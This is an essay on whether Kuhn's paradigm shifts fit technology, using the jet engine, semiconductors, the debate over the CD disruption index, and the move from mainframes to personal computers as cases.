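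The argument against the propeller began with the compressibility of air. Designers had treated air as if nothing could squeeze it, which is nearly true at low speeds. When the flow over a wing approaches the speed of sound, however, drag rises sharply and lift falls. A propeller blade is a small wing, and its tip moves through the air faster than the aircraft does, because it travels forwards and round at the same time. If the aircraft flies at speed *V*, and a propeller of diameter *D* makes *n* turns per second, the speed of the tip is

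√(*V*² + (π*nD*)²).

The tips of a propeller ten feet across, turning 1,400 times a minute, go round at about 500 miles per hour. If the aircraft is flying at 450 miles per hour, the tips move through the air at about 673, which at 30,000 feet is almost the speed of sound. The aircraft is going only two-thirds that fast. A smaller or slower-turning propeller postpones the problem, but as aircraft fly faster, their forward speed alone will eventually bring the blades to the same limit.

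Showing that the propeller would fail left open whether a jet would succeed. Buckingham had calculated how much fuel a simple jet would need in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* (1923), written for the US government. In his design, a motor-driven piston compressor supplied air to a chamber where fuel burned at constant pressure, and the hot gas escaped through a nozzle. At 250 miles per hour, the jet would use about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power, and its machinery would be heavier and more complicated. Other things being equal, it takes less power to produce a given thrust by pushing a lot of air backwards slowly than a little air fast.

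Buckingham also found that the jet's disadvantage shrinks as the aircraft flies faster. He assumed fifteen parts of air to one of fuel. If the gas leaves the nozzle at speed *S* and the aircraft flies at speed *V*, the thrust is 1 − (15/16)(*V*/*S*) of what it would be at rest, and the useful power is the thrust multiplied by *V*. With a jet speed of 3,000 miles per hour, an aircraft that speeds up from 250 to 500 miles per hour loses less than a tenth of its thrust, so it gets over 80 per cent more useful power from the same fuel. It would still burn about twice as much fuel as an aircraft whose propeller had kept its efficiency. The case for the jet therefore depended on expecting that the propeller would lose efficiency and that somebody could build a much better compressor than Buckingham's. Aerodynamics was relevant to both, since the blades of a turbine or a rotary compressor, like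 those of a propeller, are small wings.

Buckingham had limited his conclusion to "such flying speeds as are now in prospect". Langley's researchers accepted it into the 1930s and did little work on jets. According to the NASA history, Constant held that the revolution began with a few farsighted European aerodynamicists, who vaguely sensed that aircraft would soon reach a speed limit that only a radically new engine could overcome. The dates support him, because Frank Whittle first ran a jet engine on a test bench in England in 1937, before the fastest conventional aircraft began to meet dangerous compressibility effects around 1939. In August 1939 a German aircraft flew with a jet engine designed by Hans von Ohain.

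But the science does not seem to have been enough at Langley. The laboratory specialised in aerodynamics, yet its staff failed to foresee the problem. In January 1939 Eastman Jacobs, one of its leading aerodynamicists, finally ordered a review of Buckingham's calculation for speeds near 500 miles per hour. His group then worked until 1943 on a hybrid in which an ordinary piston engine drove a fan inside a duct and burning fuel heated the air behind it. Presumptive anomalies, like Kuhn's ordinary ones, seem to trouble only some competent people.

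The jet meets the six tests best if the community is the American researchers who worked on aircraft piston engines. They had a consensus. According to the NASA history, their outlook was "slaved so strongly to the piston engine", because it used so little fuel, that they did not seriously consider jets. Judging by Sloop's spark plugs, they had little sense of trouble. But they had to give up most of their old work, and they found plenty of new problems in combustion chambers and turbines.

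The evidence on standards is mixed. Low fuel consumption had been the piston engine's great merit, and jet designers sacrificed some of it for speed. Yet the army and navy refused to build an aircraft around Langley's hybrid in 1943 mainly because of its weight and fuel economy. The concepts hardly changed. Both sides meant the same things by thrust, efficiency and fuel consumption, and Jacobs's colleague Albert Sherman could reopen the question just by reworking the old problem at a higher speed. The NASA history traces Buckingham's error to his assumptions and finds no fault with the analysis that followed. The jet is therefore a borderline case of a paradigm shift for this group and a weaker one for the others.

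| Group | What it shared beforehand | What the jet changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-engine researchers | The piston engine and propeller, valued for low fuel consumption | They dropped most of their old problems, but could compare both engines in the same terms | Borderline |
| Aerodynamicists | The theory of airflow | They kept the theory and worked on higher speeds | Not a revolution |
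| Airlines | Passengers, routes and a concern with costs | They bought different aircraft | Not a community of Kuhn's kind |

### Dosi and the semiconductor

The economist Giovanni Dosi borrowed from Kuhn more directly in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He wanted to explain why technical progress keeps to fairly narrow paths instead of simply following customer demand or scientific discoveries. He defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected technical problems, based on selected principles from the natural sciences and selected materials. Engineers' normal progress within this pattern is a technological trajectory, which corresponds to Kuhn's normal science.

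Neves and Aguilar Filho, in *Dos paradigmas científicos aos tecnológicos*, quote Dosi's explanation of how to identify a paradigm, which uses semiconductors as the example. Dosi looks at the general task (amplifying and switching electrical signals), the material chosen for it (a semiconductor, specifically silicon), the physical effects that engineers exploit (such as the transistor effect), and the qualities they trade off against one another (such as circuit density, speed, noise resistance and unit cost). Once engineers have such a list, "progress" has a fairly definite meaning, which is improving these trade-offs, for example by making circuits denser without raising their cost.

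This gives a practical way to tell a new paradigm from a step along a trajectory. A vacuum tube does the same general task as a transistor, but by controlling a stream of electrons in an evacuated bulb. An engineer who moved from tubes to transistors therefore kept the task but changed the material, the physics and many of the trade-offs. An engineer who halves the size of a silicon transistor may change none of these, however profitable the improvement is. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, points out that the expected direction of change differs between technologies. People expect microprocessors to get smaller and cheaper, whereas in the 1950s and 1960s they expected cars and aeroplanes to get bigger.

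*Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995), a later statement of the theory, argues that prices influence such paths less than economists usually suppose. In the standard picture, a firm chooses from a set of known techniques and switches to another when wages or material prices change. Cimoli and Dosi argue that at any time one technique, or a very few, will usually be best whatever the prices are. If one firm needs both less labour and less material than its rival to make the same product, no change in the price of either will make the rival's method cheaper. The rival may be unable to copy the better method even with the blueprints, because much of the skill is tacit. They compare this to cooks, who can follow the same recipe and produce very different meals. This is close to Kuhn's view that scientists learn from exemplars and cannot reduce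 what they learn to rules.

Rachel Laudan, a historian of science and technology, edited the 1984 collection *The Nature of Technological Knowledge: Are Models of Scientific Change Relevant?*, to which Constant contributed a chapter. One reason for applying such models to technology was that economic explanations tended to leave out what engineers know. Seventeenth-century Britain was short of wood and so had good reason to smelt iron with coke instead of charcoal, but repeated attempts failed until Abraham Darby had some success early in the next century. Demand explains why people kept trying, but explaining the delay requires knowing which problems ironmasters could solve.

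### Objections to extending Kuhn to technology

Rival scientific theories conflict because their claims about nature are incompatible. A propeller is not a claim about nature, so it cannot contradict a jet engine. This seems to me a decisive objection to calling a machine a paradigm, but engineers' beliefs can conflict.

Someone who thought jets would never be practical and someone building one could not both be right. But both accepted the same mechanics and thermodynamics, so their disagreement was much narrower than one between scientific theories.

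Prices can also reverse a choice between technologies. After the oil embargo of 1973, jet fuel in the United States rose from twelve cents a gallon to over a dollar. *The Advanced Turboprop Project*, by Bowles and Dawson, describes how NASA responded by returning to the propeller. Its engineers found that sweeping the blades backwards made them quieter and more efficient at high speed, and they tested models at up to 0.8 times the speed of sound. By 1987 they had flown the new design and won American aviation's Collier Trophy for it. Then fuel became cheap again, and no airline or air force exchanged its jets for propellers. It is hard to imagine chemists returning to phlogiston because of a rise in prices. Cimoli and Dosi partly agree, since they think prices do little to redirect progress within a paradigm but lasting price changes can affect which paradigm people adopt.

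Old and new technologies can also suit different users, or the same user at different times. Langley's engineers wanted their aircraft to cruise economically on its piston engine and to use the jet for take-off and short bursts of speed. Such continued use of the old makes it hard for a technology as a whole to pass the replacement test, but a particular group of engineers may still pass it, as the Cleveland researchers did when they stopped working on piston engines.

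A firm is also a poor substitute for a scientific community. Scientists can converge on a solution because they see one another's work, but firms and armed forces often have good reasons to hide theirs. General Hap Arnold, the head of the US Army's air forces, learned in April 1941 that the British were about to fly a turbojet and arranged to have their engine copied in America. Langley's staff heard nothing about this until rumours reached their parent agency in May 1942, and they got solid information only in summer 1943. Even within General Electric, two teams were building jet engines without knowing about each other.

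Hardly anyone at Langley knew how far the turbojet had advanced, which explains the laboratory's loyalty to its hybrid engine more simply than resistance to a new paradigm does. When Jacobs learned of the turbojet's progress on a visit to Britain in 1943, he soon turned to how to design aircraft that would make full use of it, although he never admitted that his own project had been a mistake. It is therefore worth checking what resisters had been told before treating their resistance as a sign of incommensurability.

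In 2012, Neves and Aguilar Filho raised a related weakness in Dosi's theory, which describes a pattern of solutions but doesn't make clear which community shares it. Cimoli and Dosi had partly answered this in 1995 by referring to a "community of practitioners", such as engineers, firms and technical societies. But these examples are very different, because an engineer can learn from an exemplar, while a firm employs many people who may have learned from different ones.

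Neves and Aguilar Filho suggest supplementing Dosi's idea with the social construction of technology, a sociological approach that studies what an artefact means to each group with an interest in it. This adds the people missing from Dosi's idea, but the groups can include customers, who share no research problems and do not judge one another's solutions. The addition therefore makes the theory less like Kuhn's. Constant's communities of practitioners are a better choice for the six tests.

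### New methods that leave the old ones in place

A change can fail the replacement test and still transform a science. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls this an emplacement revolution, in which scientists adopt a major new way of working and largely keep the existing ones. His example is computational science, which he traces to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Physicists there used early electronic computers for Monte Carlo calculations, which estimate a quantity from many random trials. He also cites John Mauchly's suggestion that ENIAC, one of the first such computers, could simulate physical systems as well as do routine arithmetic.

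A simple simulation shows why the old theory remains in use. To follow a stone falling through air, a computer uses Newton's laws to find the stone's acceleration from its speed at one moment. It multiplies the acceleration by a small interval of time, adds the result to the speed, and repeats the process thousands of times. The physicist can now solve a problem that might have been too hard to solve by hand, without giving up any of Newton's mechanics. Humphreys compares the arrival of computing with that of laboratory experiments, which did not put an end to theory or observation.

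Humphreys calls this a revolution because computers have changed what it is to know something in science. No human being can check every step of a large simulation, so researchers must rely on a process that is what he calls "epistemically opaque" to them. He also argues that if every computer in the world shut down, much of today's large-scale physics and astrophysics would become impossible. In *Conceptual Sea Changes*, Humphreys (2010) adds that computational methods have reshaped the concepts and forms of representation available to scientists. An emplacement revolution may therefore pass the test of changed concepts, at least in part.

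The rise of simulation differs from a Kuhnian revolution in the role the older methods play afterwards. Newton's mechanics survived Einstein only as a tool, whereas theorists and experimenters still set problems for people who run simulations and still check their results. If the old methods continue to guide research within the same community, the new one has joined them rather than replaced them.

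Philosophers disagree about how to classify computing in science. Humphreys notes that in 2000 Manfred Stöckler denied that simulation was a revolution in method, while Silvan Schweber and Wächter argued that computational methods were a "Hacking revolution", named after Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher who studied how scientists acquire new styles of reasoning. Humphreys rejects that label too.

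Schweber (2016), in *On Kuhnian and Hacking-Type Revolutions*, explains that a style of reasoning determines what can count as evidence and which statements can be true or false. Hacking's main case was the rise of probability in the nineteenth century. A statement about a country's average lifespan, for instance, has little use until people collect figures on whole populations and have a way of reasoning about them. The new style was the statistical analysis of populations, and its language was the calculus of probabilities. Older styles, such as mathematical proof and laboratory experiment, continued alongside it.

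A Hacking-type revolution is also much broader than Kuhn's kind. It has to involve several disciplines, leads people to found or rebuild institutions, accompanies substantial social change, and usually takes a long time. Its distinguishing sign is therefore that many fields adopt the same new way of reasoning without any of them having to discard its existing theories.

Schweber applies the idea to quantum physics, and his example shows how much depends on what one judges. Atomic physicists in the mid-1920s showed the confusion and despair that Kuhn described. Schweber, however, covers the whole period from 1900 to 1980 and includes chemistry, mathematics and engineering. He emphasizes the calculation by Walter Heitler and Fritz London that explained how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule, because it gave chemists a physical basis for the chemical bond. He argues that over these decades physicists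 learned to treat the world as a series of levels (atomic, nuclear and subnuclear), each with its own theory, so that discoveries at a lower level do not upset the theory of the level above. Schweber thinks this new style of reasoning allows for more continuity with earlier knowledge than Kuhn's account does. The two descriptions can both be right, since they concern different groups over different periods.

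Schweber, citing Humphreys, counts Hacking-type revolutions as emplacement revolutions, which leave old methods in place, and says that they change the questions scientists ask and the answers they accept. A change in standards is therefore not enough to identify a Kuhnian revolution, and one also has to ask what the community gave up. Schweber's classification is consistent with Humphreys's view of computing, because a change may leave old methods in place without being as broad as a Hacking-type revolution must be.

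### Changes in the economy and the market

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technology and development, uses "paradigm" for something larger again. She defines a technological revolution as a cluster of closely connected technologies that can transform the rest of the economy. The techno-economic paradigm is the set of practices that firms gradually learn are the best way to use them. She counts five such revolutions since the 1770s, and dates each from a conspicuous event:

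- 1771: Richard Arkwright's cotton mill opens at Cromford, in England.
- 1829: the steam locomotive *Rocket* runs in trials for the Liverpool–Manchester railway.
- 1875: Andrew Carnegie's steelworks opens in Pittsburgh.
- 1908: the first Model T leaves Ford's plant in Detroit.
- 1971: Intel announces its microprocessor.

Each revolution depends on an input that is cheap, getting cheaper and useful almost everywhere, such as coal in the second and oil in the fourth. Firms reorganise as they learn to use it. Mass production favoured large hierarchies with fixed roles, and by the 1960s government ministries were organised much like big manufacturers. Perez finds that public institutions typically adopt such practices twenty or thirty years after business does, because they face less competition. People come to regard the new practices as common sense, which makes it harder for them to adapt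 to the next revolution.

That last point sounds like Kuhn, but the groups involved are different. A bank, a car factory and a ministry can all adopt the same style of management without sharing a single technical problem. The sign of a change of Perez's kind is that unrelated organisations reorganise themselves around the same cheap input, whereas the sign of Kuhn's is that specialists in one field can no longer agree on what counts as a good solution. For Perez, for example, the microprocessor opened a new era of the economy, but in Dosi's terms it looks more like a step along an existing trajectory, since it put more circuits on a piece of silicon, which semiconductor engineers were already trying to do.

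Clayton Christensen, of Harvard Business School, studied why successful firms fail. A disruptive innovation, in his sense, starts out worse than existing products by the measures most customers care about. But it is cheaper, smaller or simpler, so it finds buyers whom the leading firms have neglected. It then improves until it is good enough for the main market, and the leading firms lose customers to it. His best-known case was the computer disk drive. Engineers at the established manufacturers often built early versions of the smaller drives that later ruined their employers, but managers shelved them because the firms' biggest customers did not want them.

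If the losing firm's engineers understood the new product well enough to build it, and especially if they had already built it, then their technical framework had not failed, and the firm lost because of whom it was trying to please.

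## What citation and patent counts can show

Researchers can now look for the shifts in citation that Kuhn thought might indicate a revolution, using databases of tens of millions of papers and patents. Some have tried to score each paper or patent for how far it broke with earlier work. This evidence is attractive because it doesn't depend on the recollections of the people who won. It bears mainly on replacement, one of the six tests.

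### The CD index

The best-known score is the CD index, short for consolidation and disruption. Funk and Owen-Smith (2012) proposed it in *A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation* because a plain citation count shows how much people use an invention, but not whether it makes the earlier inventions it drew on more useful or obsolete. They tried the measure on US patents, whose citations are fairly reliable because an applicant can lose the patent by leaving out related work, listing irrelevant work weakens it, and an examiner checks the list.

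To score a paper or patent, one sorts later works into three groups and counts them:

- *Ni* is the number that cite the paper but nothing in its reference list.
- *Nj* is the number that cite both the paper and something in its reference list.
- *Nk* is the number that cite something in the reference list but not the paper.

The index is then

CD = (*Ni* − *Nj*) / (*Ni* + *Nj* + *Nk*).

In an invented example, the three counts for a paper are 60, 20 and 120. Its index is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 120), or 40/200, which is 0.20, so the paper is mildly disruptive. It would score 1 if later works cited it and none cited its predecessors. It would score −1 if every later work that cited the paper or its predecessors cited both.

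*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) illustrates the difference with two Nobel-winning papers. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62 after five years. It superseded earlier proposals such as Linus Pauling's triple helix, so later authors had little reason to cite them. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper, which gave a method for calculating the structure of electrons, scored −0.22. It applied an existing theorem that remained relevant to people who used the method.

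The third count can be much larger than the other two. Suppose the invented paper had also cited a famous textbook. The 60 papers don't cite the textbook, but 1,800 others cite it without citing the invented paper. The index would drop to 40/2,000, or 0.02, although the paper has had the same effect on its readers. *A proposal to improve the calculation of the disruption index* (2024) notes that *Nk* is usually very large and pushes most scores close to zero.

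Simultaneous discoveries cause a different problem. If two teams publish the same result a few months apart and the second cites the first, each later paper that cites both lowers the second paper's disruption score and raises the first's. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found that the index gives such pairs conflicting scores.

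### Whether disruption has declined

Park and colleagues applied the index to 25 million papers published from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents, counting citations over the five years after each appeared. The average score fell steeply in every field. In the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010, and for patents in computers and communications it fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. In titles, verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance". But in their data the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so these works became a smaller share of a growing literature.

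Critics soon found problems in the data behind this result. If a paper has no references, later papers can't cite its sources, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this score. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published charts of the score distribution, but they still counted towards the averages. Most of these patents had no recorded references, and neither did most top-scoring papers in a second database. Holst and colleagues then checked random samples of the original documents and found that 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents did cite earlier work.

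In the invented example, if the reference list were missing, all 80 citing papers would be counted as citing none of the predecessors, and the score would rise from 0.20 to 1. Older entries were more likely to be missing their references, so the average fell as record-keeping improved. When Holst and colleagues removed the works that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

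Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, found a related fault in the patent figures. Park and colleagues had left out citations to patents issued before 1976. One patent from 1980 cites thirteen patents issued between 1958 and 1974, but appeared in the data as citing none. With the missing citations restored, the average disruption score in 1980 was 0.09 rather than 0.39. It still fell to 0.05 by 2010, but the omission accounted for 88 per cent of the original decline. The distortion was smallest in information technology, probably because its patents cite fewer old ones. After also allowing for a change in patent law, Macher and colleagues found that highly disruptive patents had become more numerous, especially since 2008.

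*Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) shows that gaps in citation records can make the disruption index too high or too low. If a database missed half of the 60 papers in the invented example, the score would fall from 0.20 to about 0.06.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that they still found the decline after leaving out works without references. They also criticized SciSciNet, a database that Holst and colleagues had partly relied on. It contained about three times as many such works as Park and colleagues' own source. Many of these were not research, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. When Park and colleagues used the critics' own statistical model, a paper's predicted score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010.

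*Nature* published the critique and a reply on the same day, 12 August 2026. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline, though this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes the remaining decline as large, equal to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel laureate's. That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because Nobel-winning papers average only 0.131 on a scale that runs to 1.

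The two sides' numbers conflict less than their press statements do. A fall of 0.082 is statistically significant, but it is less than a quarter of the raw fall of 0.36 in the physical sciences, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the statistical model also adjusts for changes in citation habits. There is probably still some decline for papers, but it is much smaller than the one in the headlines. For patents, Park and colleagues ran the model on their original data, which lacks the citations from before 1976, so Macher and colleagues' objection still looks strong.

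Citation inflation is another problem. According to The Economist, Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue that the average disruption score should fall simply because the amount of work to cite keeps growing. When they reanalysed the data, they found that disruption may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, the large majority of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile the list, which includes their own work. Many of the studies use versions of the same index, so they may share its faults. The more persuasive studies avoid citations, for example by measuring how much new car models resemble earlier ones. Results for artificial intelligence are mixed. One study found that papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that patents became less disruptive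 over two decades.

### Scoring individual patents

A trend in the average is little help in judging whether any particular invention was revolutionary. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, tried to judge this for 4.7 million US patents granted between 1982 and mid-2015. They found the CD index inadequate on its own, because many supposedly disruptive patents had hardly been cited. More than 190,000 patents scored at least 0.90, but of those with a perfect 1, 53 per cent had received just one citation and another 23 per cent just two.

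Ashouri and colleagues measured a patent's impact by the number of citations it received within five years, its novelty by the number of new keyword combinations in its text, and its break with the past by its CD index. They converted each measure into a percentile rank within the patent's industry, written as a number from 0 to 1. For example, an impact score of 0.98 means that 98 per cent of patents in the industry had no more citations than this one.

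They then needed a rule for combining the ranks, and used a formula called the generalised mean:

score = (*a*₁*x*₁^σ + *a*₂*x*₂^σ + *a*₃*x*₃^σ)^(1/σ).

Here the *x*'s are the three ranks and the *a*'s are weights that add up to 1. The number σ controls how far a strong rank can make up for a weak one. When σ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary weighted average. As σ becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest of the three ranks. A patent ranked 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95 would score 0.75 under a simple average but only 0.40 if its score were its lowest rank.

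To choose σ, Ashouri and colleagues took 105 patents on inventions by members of the National Inventors Hall of Fame, an American honour, as examples of paradigm-shifting discoveries. They compared these with a random sample of patents and estimated which value of σ best fitted the difference. The best-fitting value was so far below zero that the lowest rank alone is a good approximation to the whole formula, so high impact cannot make up for a lack of novelty.

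The paper uses two thresholds. About a tenth of patents reach the looser one, 0.60. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the stricter one, 0.90. The text places it at the "99,998th percentile", presumably meaning the 99.998th, which would leave fewer than a hundred patents above it. The table lists 10,804 patents, or about 0.2 per cent of the total, which is probably the right figure because it is an actual count.

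| Patent | Impact | Novelty | Break with the past | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced television system (MIT) | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.918 |
| PageRank (Stanford) | 0.984 | 0.931 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Polymerase chain reaction | 0.989 | 0.806 | 0.973 | 0.806 |
| Early digital camera (Kodak) | 0.980 | 0.895 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| "Lab on a chip" | 0.999 | 0.566 | 0.128 | 0.13 |

PageRank, which is central to Google's search engine, ranks web pages by the links that point to them. Its patent ranks very high on all three measures but narrowly misses the stricter threshold because its lowest rank is 0.893. Its actual CD index is only about 0.16, which is still higher than that of most other patents. Most scores are near zero because, for the average patent, *Nk* is about 158 while *Ni* and *Nj* are each below 2.

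Kodak's patent on an early digital camera has almost the same impact as PageRank, but its CD index is only 0.029, which lowers its score to 0.646, just above the looser threshold. Digital photography later helped bankrupt Kodak, which had failed to exploit its early lead.

The ranking has some odd results. The television patent is the only one of the five to pass the stricter threshold, although it had nine citations after five years, compared with PageRank's thirty-one. It also seems unlikely that the patent changed its field more than the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that is one of the foundations of modern biotechnology.

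Ashouri and colleagues also checked whether their scores predict later influence. Among patents granted from 1982 to 1990, those with the highest scores received the most citations after their first five years. This suggests that the method finds inventions of lasting importance, but early citations are one of the score's three components, and patents cited early are likely to keep being cited whether or not they overturned anything.

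### How the scores relate to Kuhn's tests

A high CD index is reasonable evidence that later authors stopped needing some earlier work. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, argue that the index measures only a paper's ability to displace the most-cited work in its own reference list. In their account, a newer answer replaces an older one to the same question, as light bulbs replaced candles.

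The comparison shows how much the index differs from Kuhn's idea of a revolution. People who switched from candles to light bulbs still wanted light and got more of it. In a Kuhnian revolution, the questions and the standards for a good answer change. A citation records that one author referred to another, and two authors with quite different standards can produce the same record.

The discovery of DNA's structure, for example, came out of normal science and puzzle-solving, without any crisis, according to an editorial by Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang cited in *In Search of Outstanding Research Advances* (Mugabushaka, Sadat and Faria, 2020). If they are right, the score of 0.62 for Watson and Crick's paper reflects the decisive solution of a puzzle. Pauling's triple helix was also a rival proposal only a few months old, so its defeat did not overturn a framework biologists shared.

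The index can also miss a real revolution. While supporters of two paradigms are arguing, they are likely to cite both the new work and the work it attacks, which raises *Nj* and lowers the score. Five years may not be long enough for the argument to end. Copernicus, for example, had few converts for almost a century.

Counting new combinations of keywords is a poor way to detect changed concepts, because Kuhn's best examples involve old words with new meanings. Astronomers wrote about planets both before and after Copernicus, so a program that counts words would miss the change in what the word meant. It would also give a high score to a routine improvement described in new jargon.

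Using Hall of Fame patents builds in a different idea of importance from Kuhn's. The Hall of Fame honours inventions for advancing science and technology and benefiting the public, whether or not a community abandoned its old framework. The method could also miss a revolution in a very small speciality. A couple of dozen specialists could supply the nine citations in five years that gave the television patent an impact rank of 0.918. But if they took out few patents of their own, a new invention's impact rank would be low, and high scores on the other two measures could not make up for it because the weakest score decides. The method is better described as a way of finding prominent inventions that also displaced earlier ones.

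Scoring patents one at a time is a particular problem in computing, where large changes often combine many inventions. Ashouri and colleagues say that they look at single discoveries, not clusters of related ones. In the published version of their work, Funk and Owen-Smith explained the Kodak patent's low CD index by noting that no single patent covered the arrival of digital photography. A low score for one component is therefore weak evidence against a claim about the whole change.

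Much important software has no patent. Funk and Owen-Smith acknowledge that inventors do not patent everything, as do Ashouri and colleagues. An unpatented program gets no score rather than a low one. Research papers cover some of what patents miss, but programmers can adopt a new language or tool without publishing anything about it.

The scores also take years to become available. With a five-year window, nothing published after December 2021 could have a complete score in December 2026, which excludes much of the recent work on language models. Anyone who calls a newer system a paradigm shift because of its citations is relying on the number of citations, since the pattern that the index measures has not had time to form.

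Citations may be more useful for following a single episode over decades. Mugabushaka and colleagues describe a study by Werner Marx and Lutz Bornmann, who used citations to trace the acceptance of the Big Bang theory and found a slow, piecemeal shift with no single revolution. Other researchers map which works authors tend to cite together, as one study did for object-oriented methods in programming. Such a map can help identify a community and the works its members share, which a score for a single paper cannot do.

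## From mainframes to personal computers

The IT Law Wiki lists five paradigm shifts in the computer industry, one for each decade from the 1960s: batch processing on mainframes, time-sharing, desktop computers, networks and wireless. Whether the desktop computer was a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense depends mainly on the replacement test.

### From punched cards to the IBM PC

A mainframe is a large central computer that handles an organisation's records and calculations. In 1960 most mainframe programmers never touched the machine. They punched a program onto cards and gave the deck to an operator, who ran it in a batch with other people's jobs and returned a printout hours later. Even a missing comma meant correcting the card and waiting again. Running jobs in batches kept the processor busy, which made sense given its price. IBM rented out its 7090, a leading scientific computer of the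 time, for about $63,500 a month. A customer who ran it for 176 hours a month (one shift every working day) paid about $360 an hour, far more than a programmer earned.

Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once, each typing at a terminal. Fernando Corbató's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated it in 1961. The processor runs one person's program for a fraction of a second, saves its place and moves on to the next program. If thirty people all want the processor and each gets a tenth of a second, nobody waits more than about three seconds for another turn. The wait is usually shorter, because at any moment most people at terminals are reading or thinking.

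Computers also became smaller. In 1965 the Digital Equipment Corporation began selling its PDP-8 minicomputer for $18,000, which a single laboratory could afford. The microprocessor, introduced in 1971, put a whole central processor on one chip. In January 1975 the cover of *Popular Electronics* advertised the Altair 8800, a kit that cost about $400 and used an Intel microprocessor. The basic kit had 256 bytes of memory and no keyboard or screen, so its owner entered programs by flipping switches. Hobbyists still bought thousands. In 1977 Apple, Commodore and Tandy began selling finished machines, and in 1979 the spreadsheet program VisiCalc gave office managers a reason to want one.

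IBM released its Personal Computer in August 1981. It bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and published enough of the design for other firms to make add-ons and, soon, copies. IBM's PC business grew to $4 billion. According to Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson's *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (2012), it would have been the third-largest computer company in the world if it had been independent.

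Data-processing departments ran mainframes and wrote payroll and billing programs. Computer architects designed processors and memory systems, while a smaller group of researchers worked on interactive computing. Hobbyists built and programmed the early microcomputers, and firms sold all these machines.

### What carried over

The personal computer kept the basic design of the mainframe. Both are stored-program computers, which hold their instructions in the same memory as their data and carry them out one after another. Much of the early software also came from larger machines. Microsoft's first product was a version of BASIC for the Altair, an early personal computer. John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz had created BASIC for time-sharing at Dartmouth College. Paul Allen and Bill Gates had no Altair when they wrote their version, so they simulated one on a time-shared DEC computer at Harvard. The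 IBM PC's operating system closely followed CP/M, an earlier microcomputer system that had taken several of its commands from DEC. Microsoft's 1983 version added folders within folders, which the time-sharing systems Multics and Unix already had.

Early personal computers lacked some important mainframe techniques. The processor in the first IBM PC had no memory protection, which stops one program from overwriting another or the operating system, so a single faulty program could crash the whole machine. It also had no virtual memory, which lets a program behave as if it had a large memory of its own.

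Virtual memory usually works by dividing memory into pages. Suppose each page holds 4,096 bytes and a program reads address 10,000. That address is 1,808 bytes into page 2, counting from page 0. The hardware checks a table, finds that page 2 is in block 7 of the real memory, and reads from address 7 × 4,096 + 1,808, which is 30,480. If page 2 is on the disk instead, the operating system first copies it into memory. Two programs can therefore both use "address 10,000" without interfering with each other, and a program can be larger than the memory installed.

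Intel's engineers added these features as chips became able to hold more transistors:

| Technique | An early example on large computers | On Intel's processors for PCs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory protection | IBM System/360, 1964 | 80286, 1982 |
| A family of models that run the same programs | IBM System/360, 1964 | 80286, which also ran programs for the earlier 8086 |
| Virtual memory with pages | Atlas, at Manchester, 1962 | 80386, 1985 |
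| A small, fast cache memory | IBM System/360 Model 85, 1968 | 80486, 1989 |
| Several operating systems sharing one machine | IBM's CP-67, late 1960s | Special hardware support from 2005 |

The delays were mostly due to cost. Microprocessor architects knew about virtual memory in 1975, but they could not yet fit it on a cheap chip. Mainframes also adopted technology from smaller computers, and IBM has built its mainframes out of microprocessors since the mid-1990s. The World Economic Forum's 2016 essay *The computer revolution* describes new computing technologies as often "enveloping" their predecessors instead of only replacing them. That describes this case well, and it counts against a Kuhnian revolution, because a new framework incompatible with the old one could not absorb it so easily.

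### Mainframes and central computing today

Mainframes are still a substantial business. IBM told investors that revenue from its current mainframe line, Z, rose 48 per cent in 2025 at constant exchange rates, to its highest annual level in about twenty years. According to IBM's *2025 Annual Report*, the newest model, the z17, helped drive a 10 per cent rise in infrastructure revenue.

Z revenue then fell by 42 per cent from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026 (IBM, 2026) and by 20 per cent in the third (IBM, 2026). The product cycle makes these figures look worse than they are. Customers buy heavily when a new model comes out and then keep it for years, and IBM had warned in January that this cycle would weigh on sales after the first quarter. After a rise of 48 per cent, annual revenue would have to fall by about a third to return to its 2024 level.

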